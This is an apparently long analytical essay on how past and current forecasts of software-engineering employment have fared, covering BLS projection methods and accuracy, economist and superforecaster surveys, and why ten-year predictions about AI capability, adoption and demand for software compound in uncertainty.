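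He was right about the computers. In 1986, Brooks wrote that many people used a computer every day without ever writing a program, and that spreadsheets were doing jobs that had once required custom code. But programmers didn't disappear, and the United States still had about 700,000 working full-time in 2000.

Others drew the gloomier conclusion that Martin's title suggests. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (Gorelik, 2026) reproduces a 1987 article from the Israeli newspaper Maariv headlined "programming, a profession with no future". In it, an expert said that the new tools halved development time, and that American students were turning away from computer science because demand was falling. The field boomed in the 1990s, and people who had followed that advice into other careers missed it.

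Brooks made the opposite kind of forecast in 1986, predicting that no technology or management method would by itself make software development ten times more productive within ten years. He divided the work into its essence, which is deciding exactly what a program should do and how its parts fit together, and its accidents, such as the labor of expressing those decisions in code. Removing all the accidents would raise output tenfold only if they took up at least nine-tenths of the time, and Brooks doubted they did.

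Brooks's ten years ended in 1996 without a tool of that kind. The GitHub data from the AI era also fit his argument, since AI tools increased releases far less than lines of code. But he counted design and testing as essential work, and agents now do some of both, so his limit on productivity could eventually stop applying. He also expected expert systems, the leading AI technology of the 1980s, to give inexperienced programmers the accumulated wisdom of the best ones. Expert systems never did much of this, but GitHub Copilot arguably did in 2022, when it helped beginners the most.

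### Edward Yourdon changes his mind

In *Decline and Fall of the American Programmer* (1992), Edward Yourdon, a well-known authority on software methods, predicted "massive unemployment among the ranks of American programmers" by the end of the decade. He expected foreign competition, rather than new tools, to do to programmers what Japanese carmakers had done to American autoworkers in the 1970s.

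Rosenblatt (1997), in *Death March author Ed Yourdon admits he was wrong*, gives a deliberately cynical summary of the book's reasoning. In this summary, large software projects need strict procedures in which designers make all the decisions and programmers only carry them out. Firms can train people in India or the Philippines to do that for a small fraction of an American salary, and modern telecommunications let them work on American projects, so American programmers are overpaid and unnecessary.

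By the late 1990s, employers were complaining of a shortage of programmers. *The Decline and Fall of the American Programmer*, an article in *Communications of the ACM* that borrowed Yourdon's title, reported that some companies wanted thousands of programmers and engineers, and that large multinationals wanted tens of thousands. Part of that demand came from the Y2K problem, which required firms to repair old programs that stored years as two digits.

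Yourdon had already reversed himself in *Rise and Resurrection of the American Programmer* (1996), where he checked his earlier claims one by one. He now thought the most productive teams were small and chose their own tools and methods. He also accepted that it mattered how well programmers communicated with the people they worked for. Customers often preferred adequate software now to perfect software later. All of this favored programmers close to the customer over distant ones following detailed instructions.

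Yourdon (2000) wrote an article called *The Programmer Shortage*. After the technology crash he published *Outsource*, which returned to the subject of programming jobs leaving the country, according to the trade magazine Datamation.

### The offshoring forecasts

In 2002 the research firm Forrester forecast that 3.3 million American service jobs would move abroad by 2015, including more than 470,000 in computing. The economist Alan Blinder estimated in 2007 that firms could move between 22 and 29 percent of all US jobs abroad within a decade or two. He scored occupations by how easily firms could move them, and gave computer programmers the maximum score of 100. Blinder stressed that these jobs could move, but he didn't forecast how many would.

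The best comparison covers full-time employees in a US household survey, which Gorelik reproduces:

| | 2000 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | about 700,000 | 425,000 | about −40% |
| Software developers | about 700,000 | 1,710,000 | about +140% |
| Both | about 1,400,000 | 2,135,000 | about +50% |

Offshoring did happen on a large scale. Many of the firms in Raymond and Dillon's study of Copilot already had staff in India. But American employment in the two occupations together grew by half, because firms were expanding at home as well as abroad. Forrester forecast how many jobs would move abroad, but many people took its number as a forecast of how far US employment would fall. Nobody can check the number directly, because official statistics don't record when a firm creates a job in Bangalore that it might have created in Boston.

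Blinder's ranking did better. It listed computer programmers, who work from other people's specifications, as the easiest to replace with programmers abroad, and their numbers fell. It is unclear how much of that fall was due to offshoring, because some programmers were just retitled as software developers.

### Frey and Osborne's probabilities

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated how likely it was that computers could take over each of 702 US occupations. They concluded that 47 percent of American workers were in high-risk occupations, which computers could perhaps take over within a decade or two.

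Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine job characteristics in O*NET, such as how much originality, persuasion or finger dexterity a job requires, and applied it to all 702 occupations. The model gave computer programmers a 48 percent probability of automation, developers of systems software 13 percent, and developers of applications 4 percent.

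Frey and Osborne's ranking of these occupations looks very good so far. BLS counted 62 percent fewer computer programmers in 2024 than in 2011, while the number of software developers grew from about a million in 2012 to 1.7 million in 2025. But the reasoning behind the ranking has held up poorly. Frey and Osborne rated developers as safe because their work seemed to need creativity that computers lacked. Ten years later, Eloundou and colleagues rated software work as highly exposed to language models, and developers now hand much of it to agents. Employment of developers kept growing even as their work became easier to automate, which a probability of automation can't explain. Most of the decline in computer programmers also happened before AI could write useful code, so the kind of automation Frey and Osborne had in mind didn't cause it.

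The probabilities are also hard to score because Frey and Osborne estimated whether a job could technically be automated, not whether employers would automate it, and gave only a loose date.

### Dario Amodei's short-range predictions

Recent predictions by AI company leaders are easier to check because they cover short periods. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months (by September 2025) and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve (by March 2026). He added that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and make the main design decisions, at least for a while.

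The first part was wrong as a claim about the whole industry. Only 14 percent of the developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey used agents daily, so AI can hardly have written 90 percent of the profession's code. The second part was also too early, since the figure was still only 40 percent in April 2026.

For the heaviest users, however, he was roughly right within about a year. Demirer and colleagues found that developers who adopted all three generations of AI tools produced 1,630 percent more lines of code. Someone who used to write 100 lines would now produce 1,730, so even if they still typed 100 by hand, AI would have written 94 percent of the total.

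The same arithmetic shows why AI's share of code is a poor guide to jobs, since in this example AI writes nearly all the code while the person still writes as much as before. Employment of experienced American developers held up throughout the period. Amodei hadn't predicted a drop, although many people who repeated the 90 percent figure took it as a forecast of mass layoffs.

In January 2026 he made a stronger claim, that AI models might be six to twelve months away from doing most, maybe all, of what software engineers do from start to finish. The twelve months end in January 2027. He didn't make clear whether the models would be able to do the work or would be doing it at most companies. Up to April 2026, people using Claude Code still made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Anthropic's own agents spent much of the summer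 waiting for people to answer them.

On this evidence, AI does most of the execution, but engineers don't yet hand over the whole job. The prediction probably won't come true on time for the profession as a whole, though newer models have come out since the April data. He separately warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs by 2030.

### Why the job forecasts went wrong

Forecasters who were wrong about jobs often had a reasonable view of the technology. FORTRAN made coding much cheaper, spreadsheets let people work without programmers, and firms learned to develop software abroad. But the forecasters usually assumed, wrongly, that people would want about the same amount of software. In terms of the employment formula, they estimated how much output per worker would rise and ignored the elasticity of demand. Zepcevski, in a dissertation on the history of software, adds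 that the new languages led to more elaborate systems, which created more work for programmers.

Some forecasters also got the technology wrong. Simon expected machines to match people decades too early, and Yourdon misjudged how software teams work. Amodei's errors were mostly about how quickly ordinary companies would adopt tools that his own staff already used.

The mood of the time probably influenced these forecasts too. Yourdon was pessimistic in 1992, just after a recession, and optimistic during the boom of 1996. After the crash of 2000 to 2002, he was worried about offshoring again. Forrester published its forecast near the bottom of the same slump. Martin, writing during a shortage of programmers, predicted that there would be too few. Forecasters seem to assume that current hiring conditions will continue, which is a reason to be careful with predictions made since the hiring downturn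 of 2022.

### How much reassurance the record offers

Gorelik concludes from this history that tools have always automated the chore of writing code and left people to decide what it should do. He admits he could be completely wrong. His list is also a biased sample, since he collected predictions that programming would end, and people quote these because they look foolish now.

Correct forecasts are easier to forget than failed ones. *Software's Chronic Crisis* (1994) reported a prediction by 22 software leaders that changes in computer use over the next few years would make the first personal computer revolution look small. The spread of the internet soon proved them right, but their prediction is rarely cited as a lesson in forecasting. Keypunch operators, who typed data and programs onto cards, did disappear, and anyone who predicted that in 1965 was right. A history of warnings about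 programmers covers only an occupation that survived, so a fair record would also include telephone switchboard operators, whose work automatic switches took over.

Even if every earlier warning was a false alarm, the risk wouldn't be zero. A standard rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance that something will happen next time as (times it has happened + 1) / (times it could have happened + 2). After eight false alarms out of eight, the rule gives a 1/10 chance that the next warning comes true. It also assumes that the next warning resembles the earlier ones, which people dispute. Unlike FORTRAN, which couldn't decide what a program should do, an AI agent can at least propose a design and test it.

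A forecast can be wrong for a long time and then come true. A prediction in 1830 that power looms would destroy American textile jobs would have been wrong for more than a century, because cheaper cloth attracted new buyers, but right by 2011. Demand for software has risen for about 70 years, and nobody knows how close it is to saturation.

The old warnings were also mostly about programmers in general, whereas the most worrying evidence today concerns beginners. The number of software developers more than doubled between 2000 and 2019, but we can't infer from that growth whether firms will keep hiring 22-year-olds once AI can do beginners' first tasks. Employment of the youngest American developers has already fallen by about a fifth, though it is unclear how much of the fall AI caused and whether it will last.

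## What do current forecasts say about 2030, 2035 and beyond?

Current forecasts for software engineers range from steady growth to the loss of whole kinds of jobs. BLS projects 10 percent more software developers and testers in 2035 than in 2025. Most economists expect AI to change the job market slowly, but the head of one AI company has warned that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent by 2030. Almost all of these forecasts, like the old warnings about programmers, cover whole occupations or the whole economy, and none includes a figure for junior developers.

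### How BLS builds a ten-year projection

Every year BLS projects employment ten years ahead in about 800 occupations. It starts with the whole country and works down:

1. It projects the labor force, meaning everyone who will be working or looking for work in the final year.
2. It projects the size of the economy, assuming full employment. Nearly everyone in the labor force has a job, so the total number of jobs follows almost directly from the first step.
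3. It divides output and jobs among about 300 industries.
4. It estimates each occupation's share of the jobs in each industry, and adds up the results.

Suppose a country has two industries. Software firms employ 1,000 people, 400 of them developers, and banks employ 2,000 people, 100 of them developers. BLS expects software firms to grow by 20 percent and banks to shrink by 5 percent. If the share of developers in each industry stays the same, there will be 480 developers at software firms and 95 at banks, or 575 in all, up 15 percent. If analysts judge that AI will let software firms manage with 38 percent developers instead of 40, the total is 551, up 10 percent, so a change of two percentage points in one industry removes about a third of the growth.

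BLS assumes full employment and ties the number of jobs to the number of workers, so it never projects a labor shortage or surplus. If AI put a million people out of work for good, the projection would not show it, because the method would place them in other occupations.

In the technical note to its August 2026 release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) considers how its projections would change if AI made productivity grow faster than the historical pace it assumes. If productivity growth rose by the same amount in every industry, projected output would be higher but the projected number of jobs would stay the same. The job numbers would change only if AI raised productivity more in some industries than in others, and BLS says it has no data for estimating those differences.

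### The projection for 2035

BLS published these figures in August 2026:

| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected jobs in 2035 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,717,800 | 1,892,600 | +10% |
| Software quality analysts and testers | 187,600 | 198,200 | +6% |
| Developers and testers together | 1,905,400 | 2,090,800 | +10% |
| Computer programmers | 110,800 | 102,700 | −7% |
| All occupations | 170.3 million | 176.2 million | +3.5% |

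BLS expects demand for developers to come from new software for AI, robotics and internet-connected devices, and from spending on security. It projects about 17,500 more developer jobs a year, or 1 percent, which isn't a boom even though BLS labels the growth "much faster than average". Some employers move people between the titles of programmer and developer, and counting the two jobs together gives growth of 9 percent.

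The employment formula gives the growth in software purchases needed to support BLS's projection of 10 percent more developers. By James Bessen's figures, output per developer has recently grown 6 percent a year. If that continued for ten years, each developer would produce 1.79 times as much, and 10 percent more developers would produce 1.97 times as much in total. Customers would therefore have to buy about 7 percent more software every year, which is less than the recent growth of 9.3 percent. But if agents raised output per developer by 15 percent a year, purchases would have to grow by 16 percent a year to support the same number of jobs. BLS's projection is therefore quite cautious if recent growth rates continue, and optimistic if productivity speeds up much more than demand does.

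The projection for programmers already looks doubtful. Last year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected that their number would fall by 7,200, from 121,200 in 2024 to 114,000 in 2034. Its latest figures show 110,800 programmers in 2025, already below the level projected for 2034. BLS now projects a further loss of 8,100 over ten years, after a loss of 10,400 in the last year alone. Some of that drop may be due to retitling or survey error, but the projected tenfold slowdown still needs an explanation.

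Computer programmers also don't appear in BLS's *Fastest declining occupations*, which lists 30 occupations with projected declines ranging from 34 percent (word processors and typists) to 14 percent. Data entry keyers are on the list, with a 26 percent decline. Programmers ranked first in Anthropic's measure of observed exposure, so BLS evidently doesn't translate exposure directly into job losses.

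### Four years of shrinking growth

BLS has cut the projected growth of developers and testers three times in a row:

| Year published | Period covered | Projected growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2021–31 | 25% |
| 2023 | 2022–32 | 25% |
| 2024 | 2023–33 | 17% |
| 2025 | 2024–34 | 15% |
| 2026 | 2025–35 | 10% |

A slower economy explains little of this, since BLS's projected growth for all jobs fell only from 4.0 percent in the 2023–33 edition to 3.5 percent in the current one.

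BLS has also lowered the number of developers it expects in a given year. *AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025), based on the 2023–33 edition, gives 1,995,700 developers in 2033, while the new edition gives 1,892,600 in 2035. Assuming steady growth, the new edition implies about 1,858,000 developers in 2033, or 138,000 fewer than before. About a quarter of that gap had opened by 2025, because the country added only 25,700 developers in two years when the older path required 60,700. The rest comes from the slower growth BLS expects after 2025. These comparisons are approximate, since BLS may revise the way it counts jobs between editions.

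Three cuts in a row suggest that BLS adjusts its projections gradually, though they don't mean the next revision will also be downward. If a forecaster fully accounted for new information each time, its next revision would be about as likely to be up as down. An agency that waits for convincing evidence tends to make several small changes in the same direction. BLS's 2026 to 2036 projections, due in 2027, will be the next test of this pattern.

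### Why BLS adjusts cautiously for AI

To account for AI, BLS staff look at exposure scores, read research and interview experts, then change an occupation's projected share of jobs in an industry where they find convincing evidence. According to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, most of these changes are in computer and mathematical work, arts and media, business administration and legal services, but some adjust or remove factors from earlier editions, so AI isn't the reason for every change.

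The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs by 2035, partly because of AI-powered automation. It is much less certain about software, and in presentation slides it describes the expected effect of generative AI on computer occupations as mixed. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) explains the agency's approach through case studies of individual occupations. BLS noted in 2025 that AI can make developers more productive by helping them write, test and document code, but that firms may also need more developers to build and maintain AI systems.

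BLS gives two reasons for caution. Technology has usually changed occupations gradually, because employers take time to work out how to use it. And with no data on how AI will affect different industries, larger adjustments would be "highly speculative". Caution is also practical, because school counselors use these figures to advise students and states use them to decide which training programs to fund, and projections that changed with every new AI model would be of little use to either.

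Still, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) acknowledges that if technology advances much faster than it has historically, its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results". It gives no probability that this will happen, and its new AI exposure ratings don't provide one. BLS warns that three of the five measures it combined in those ratings reflect what AI could do in mid-2023 at the latest, before coding agents were in general use.

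### How accurate past projections were

BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* compares the agency's projections for 2014 to 2024 with what happened. The projections were right about whether an occupational group would grow or shrink 86 percent of the time. That is only slightly better than predicting growth for every group, which would have been right 82 percent of the time because 18 of the 22 major groups grew.

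BLS did worse on the size of the changes, projecting average growth of 6.5 percent when the actual figure was 12.9 percent. It attributes the gap to the recoveries after the Great Recession and the pandemic, which its method isn't designed to predict.

Nobody else makes independent projections of this kind, so BLS compared its own with a naive model in which every occupation keeps the same share of all jobs. If developers were 1 percent of workers in 2014, the naive model makes them 1 percent in 2024. The table adds up the errors in each occupation's share of jobs, so a lower number is better:

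| | BLS | Naive model |
|---|---|---|
| Total error, 22 major groups | 9.6 | 11.5 |
| Total error, detailed occupations | 19.6 | 21.1 |
| Detailed occupations where it was closer | 475 | 345 |
| Error for computer and mathematical occupations | 0.45 | 0.62 |

For detailed occupations, BLS's projections had only 7 percent less error than the naive model, which assumes that each occupation's share of jobs stays the same. BLS did better on computer and mathematical occupations but still missed most of the change. The group's share of jobs rose by 0.62 percentage points, which was the naive model's error, while BLS had expected a rise of about 0.17. In an economy with 170 million jobs, the 0.45-point difference is about 765,000 jobs.

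An outside review, *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner, 2024), also found that BLS usually gets the direction of change right but has underestimated the total shift between occupations by a factor of two to three. In its most striking case, the number of data scientists grew by 553 percent when BLS had projected 23 percent, though part of that growth probably came from employers giving a fashionable new title to people who already analyzed data. BLS also expected retail sales jobs to hold steady just before they began to fall, and expected the long decline in secretarial jobs to level off, with little support from past data.

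Heppner recommends that BLS publish a range of uncertainty with each projection, which it still doesn't do. If its usual error repeats, employment of developers will grow by more than 10 percent and employment of programmers will fall by much more than 7 percent. That is a guide only if BLS has the direction right, and people disagree about the direction for developers.

### What economists and forecasters expect

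*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent survey of opinion, and it covers the whole US economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it collected numerical forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate predictions. Participants spent an average of eight hours answering.

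Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and ended up with 121, or 2.5 percent. Only two of the economists were among the famous names they had hoped to include, and just over a third were from North America. Weighting the economists' answers to correct for differences in experience and location changed the results little, but it can't correct for whatever makes someone willing to spend a day forecasting AI.

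Respondents first gave the probability that each of three scenarios would best describe AI in 2030. Each scenario covers research, creative work, robots and more, but all three include a test in software:

- In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days.
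- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses every freelance software engineer.

A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. Economists gave the slow scenario an average probability of 38.6 percent, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14.0 percent. Superforecasters were a little more skeptical, giving slow progress 45.0 percent and rapid progress 12.6 percent. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account of the survey, reports that AI experts put a combined 62 percent on moderate or rapid progress, almost the same as economists.

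The economists disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario less than a 17 percent chance, and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more. Their answers are also becoming outdated. By late 2026, agents could already do many software tasks that take a skilled person a day, so the slow scenario is already close to the present, at least for software.

The main question about work was about the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025. The table gives the median economist's forecast. The ranges in parentheses run from the typical economist's 10th percentile to their 90th. The researchers asked for these percentiles in only two cases.

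| | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| Moderate AI progress | 60.7% | 57.0% |
| Rapid AI progress | 59.3% (54.7–62.3) | 55.0% (45.5–61.0) |
| All possibilities considered | 61.0% (57.3–65.0) | 58.3% (50.0–65.0) |

Much of the decline comes from an aging population rather than AI. Comparing the slow and rapid scenarios, Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid AI progress would mean about 10 million fewer workers in 2050. The forecast ranges are wide, though, and roughly double in width between 2030 and 2050. A quarter of superforecasters expected 36 percent or fewer of adults to be in the labor force in 2050 if AI progress was rapid.

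The researchers showed each respondent 10 of 43 broad occupational groups and asked them to rank the groups by expected change in employment from 2025 to 2030 and mark which would grow. Information and communications technology professionals, the group that includes software developers, ranked 21st, in the middle of the list and among the groups expected to grow. Technicians in the same field, such as support staff, ranked 31st, among the groups expected to shrink. Health professionals ranked first and keyboard clerks last.

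This is thin evidence because each of the 69 economists ranked 10 groups, so only about 16 judged any one group. The rankings also barely changed when respondents assumed rapid progress, even though AI outperforms every freelance software engineer in that scenario. Perhaps they expected employers to adopt AI slowly, or demand for software to grow as fast as AI's abilities. They might also have given little thought to one occupation in a very long questionnaire. The number of economists who expected an occupation to grow was unrelated to its exposure to AI.

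The survey's closest measure of junior developers' job prospects is the unemployment rate at ages 20 to 24, which was 7.9 percent in 2025. The median economist expects 9.5 percent in 2030, or 11 percent if AI progress is rapid. AI experts expect 14 percent in the rapid case. Economists expect 9 percent even if progress is slow, so they expect the job market for young people to get somewhat worse however fast AI advances.

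Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes was mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would improve. The next few models may therefore not settle the argument, because two economists could watch the same agent complete a month of programming work and still disagree about whether firms will hire more developers.

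### Open predictions by executives and their critics

Executives tend to make bolder predictions than economists, and some of them are hard to check. The introduction to Karger and colleagues' paper collects several from both groups:

| Who | Date | Prediction | When it can be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | AI could push overall unemployment to 10–20 percent | 2030 |
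| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2025 | "Whole classes of jobs" will disappear, along with unprecedented new wealth | No date |
| Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase | 2025 | AI "will eliminate jobs" | No date |
| OECD, a club of mostly rich countries | 2025 | AI adds 0.4–1.3 percentage points a year to growth in labor productivity in highly exposed countries | About 2035 |
| Wharton Budget Model, University of Pennsylvania | 2025 | AI raises productivity and GDP by 1.5 percent in total | 2035 |
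| Daron Acemoglu, MIT | 2024 | AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth | About 2034 |

Amodei's prediction is the easiest of the executives' to check, because the government publishes the unemployment rate every month. It also conflicts sharply with the survey. The typical economist's 90th percentile for unemployment in 2030 was 7.8 percent overall, and 9.9 percent if AI progress was rapid. So even with extremely capable AI, the typical economist saw slightly less than a one-in-ten chance of unemployment reaching the bottom of Amodei's range. The typical AI expert's 90th percentile in the rapid scenario was 10.8 percent, just inside that range.

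However, Amodei said that AI "could" do this and gave no probability. If unemployment is 6 percent in 2030, he can reply that his statement was a warning, or that governments acted in time. Altman's and Dimon's predictions are even harder to prove wrong, since every large technology has eliminated some jobs and neither man gave a date.

The critics' forecasts are also hard to check. Acemoglu's figure adds up to a productivity gain of less than 1 percent over ten years, while the top of the OECD's range adds up to about 14 percent. They measure productivity differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but that doesn't explain most of the gap. Acemoglu thinks most of the tasks AI can now affect either have little value or can't yet be automated reliably. Nobody will observe how fast productivity would have grown without AI, so economists will probably still be arguing in 2035 about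 which forecast was closer. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's claim that AI "won't" replace software engineers has no date, which makes it as hard to refute as Altman's.

BLS's figures for developers stop at 2035, and forecasts further ahead are about AI in general. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers published in 2024, the median respondent expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2047. That would include software engineering, although people might still hire humans for work they preferred humans to do.

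Forecasts for the whole economy can also be right while software engineers fare very differently. Software developers hold about 1 percent of American jobs. If half of them lost their jobs and none found other work, the unemployment rate would rise by only about half a percentage point, which is a normal year-to-year change. The median economist expects a steady national unemployment rate of 5 percent in 2030, which would be compatible with either a collapse in software employment or a hiring boom.

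## Why do predictions lose reliability over ten years?

An error in estimating how fast developers' output is growing barely affects a one-year forecast, but over ten years it can compound enough to change the forecast from a shrinking profession to a booming one. A longer period also leaves more time for unforeseen events, such as a new kind of AI model or a change in tax law.

### How small differences compound

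In the employment formula, the number of jobs is proportional to A^(e−1), where A is output per worker and e is the price elasticity of demand for software. Suppose forecasters disagree only about whether output per worker will grow by 5 or 20 percent a year and whether e is 0.5 or 1.5. The table gives the number of jobs as a multiple of today's number.

| Growth in output per worker | Elasticity | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
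|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 5% a year | 1.5 | 1.02 | 1.13 | 1.28 |
| 20% a year | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 20% a year | 1.5 | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.49 |

The results run from 0.91 to 1.10 after one year and from 0.40 to 2.49 after ten. Applied to the 1.7 million American software developers of 2025, they give 1.57 to 1.88 million jobs after one year and 0.69 to 4.27 million after ten. This is an illustration, not a forecast. No row has a probability, and the formula leaves out a lot, including market power and AI systems that fill positions themselves.

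The range widens this fast because each row repeats the same error every year. Suppose instead that output grew 20 percent a year and a coin toss decided each year whether e was 0.5 or 1.5. Good and bad years would partly cancel, and the number of jobs after ten years would have about a two-in-three chance of being between 0.83 and 1.20 times today's. But demand for software doesn't change at random like this, so someone who overestimates it this year will probably overestimate it next year too.

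Early data don't help much in choosing between the rows. If output grows 5 percent a year, jobs rise or fall by only about 2 percent in the first year, depending on e, and an ordinary swing in hiring can hide a change that small.

### The pace of AI capability

Researchers can estimate fairly well what AI can do today, at least on tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR tests models on a large set of tasks that people have also done, and rates each task by how long people took. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of task the best models can complete has doubled about every four months.

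*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The task lengths were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error equals about five months of progress, which is tolerable in a one-year forecast.

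Small errors in the doubling time matter more over ten years. If task length doubles every 4.4 months instead of every 4, the projected length after ten years is more than six times smaller. The projection makes no sense anyway, because doubling every four months for ten years multiplies task length by a billion. A model that can now do an hour's work would by 2036 do a task that takes a person half a million working years. The trend will have to slow or lose its meaning long before then, and the data so far don't show when.

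The measure is also weaker on work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would reject roughly half of AI agents' code changes that pass a standard benchmark's tests. An employer choosing between an agent and a junior developer cares whether maintainers would accept the code.

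### How well people have predicted AI

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people, including superforecasters and subject experts, made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyzed the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Overall, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate.

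The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that both groups underestimated how well language models would score on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The superforecasters underestimated the scores more. These forecasts covered three years or less, and the participants had incentives to be accurate. A likely reason is that good forecasters start from how often things changed in the past, which works well for elections and wars but fails when a trend suddenly steepens.

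Expert surveys have been unstable too. In the survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the estimated date when AI would outperform humans at every task was 2047, down from 2060 in a survey a year earlier. In forecasts that Karger and colleagues finished collecting in February 2026, economists gave the "slow" scenario a 39 percent chance of best describing 2030. Software agents had nearly reached that scenario by the end of 2026.

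Forecasters have also expected AI to advance or spread too quickly. Herbert Simon expected machines to match people decades too early, and Dario Amodei expected ordinary companies to hand their coding to AI sooner than they did. In recent years, forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate how much it changes workplaces, so correcting for one error doesn't correct for the other.

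### Is progress speeding up?

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra and Denain, 2026), fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Extending the first line for ten years gives a fall of 0.22, while extending the second gives 1.56, but the second line is based on less than a year of models.

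*gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation for the drop. It points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so the drop could be a single catch-up that reflects two years of ordinary research. This fits the list of models in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), where GPT-5.2 scores little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. The post's author doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that its test data are limited.

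Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a model can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve problems. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). In December, METR researchers noted that OpenAI's loss data broke from their earlier trend while two capability indexes did not (Techkoll, 2026, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*). They hypothesized that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

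METR also assessed how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

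The LessWrong user nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the pace of progress in OpenAI's models similarly doubled in 2024, with the arrival of reasoning models, which reason at length before answering. Anthropic's models may have made the same jump a year later. If so, each company sped up once, and there is no sign yet of AI improving itself faster and faster. Epoch AI, a research group, also dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, though one of its four measures showed none.

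Whether AI progress makes one jump or keeps accelerating hardly matters for a forecast of 2027, but it matters a great deal for 2036. If capabilities advanced at 1.3 times the old pace for a decade, the models of 2036 would be ahead of today's by 13 years of progress at the old pace. At three times the old pace, they would be 30 years ahead, and self-reinforcing progress would put them even further ahead.

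### How fast firms adopt it

We can partly measure adoption by individual developers, though Stack Overflow's and JetBrains' surveys give widely different figures for how many use agents daily. It is much harder to measure how far companies have reorganized their work. The firm that ordered its engineers to double their output took ten months, while nine in ten executives in a four-country survey saw no effect on employment or productivity over three years.

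New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Suppose 10 percent of software teams have rebuilt their work around agents, and the share will reach 90 percent after either 8 or 20 years. On a standard S-curve, the share after one year would be 16 percent in the fast case and 12 percent in the slow one, too close for a typical survey to distinguish reliably. After ten years the shares would be 96 and 50 percent. The difference would be obvious by then, but students who had chosen a degree based on the wrong curve would already be several years into their careers.

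### Demand for software

Demand is probably the least understood of these unknowns, and its elasticity will also change. The elasticity of demand for cotton cloth fell almost to zero, so a good estimate for software in 2026 might be useless by 2033.

A change of this kind can make a forecast look right for years before it fails. Suppose output per developer grows 20 percent a year, and e is 1.5 for five years and then 0.5 for five more. The number of jobs grows by 58 percent by the fifth year, so a forecast of a boom looks right. By the tenth year, the number is exactly what it was at the start. Nobody could have predicted the reversal from the first five years of job figures, because it depends on how many uses for software customers have left.

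### Law and liability

The laws that will affect software engineering jobs in 2036 are hard to predict. In 2017, Congress passed a tax change that made software developers more expensive to employ from 2022. In 2025, it reversed the change for work done in the United States. A forecaster making a ten-year prediction in 2016 would have needed to predict both decisions.

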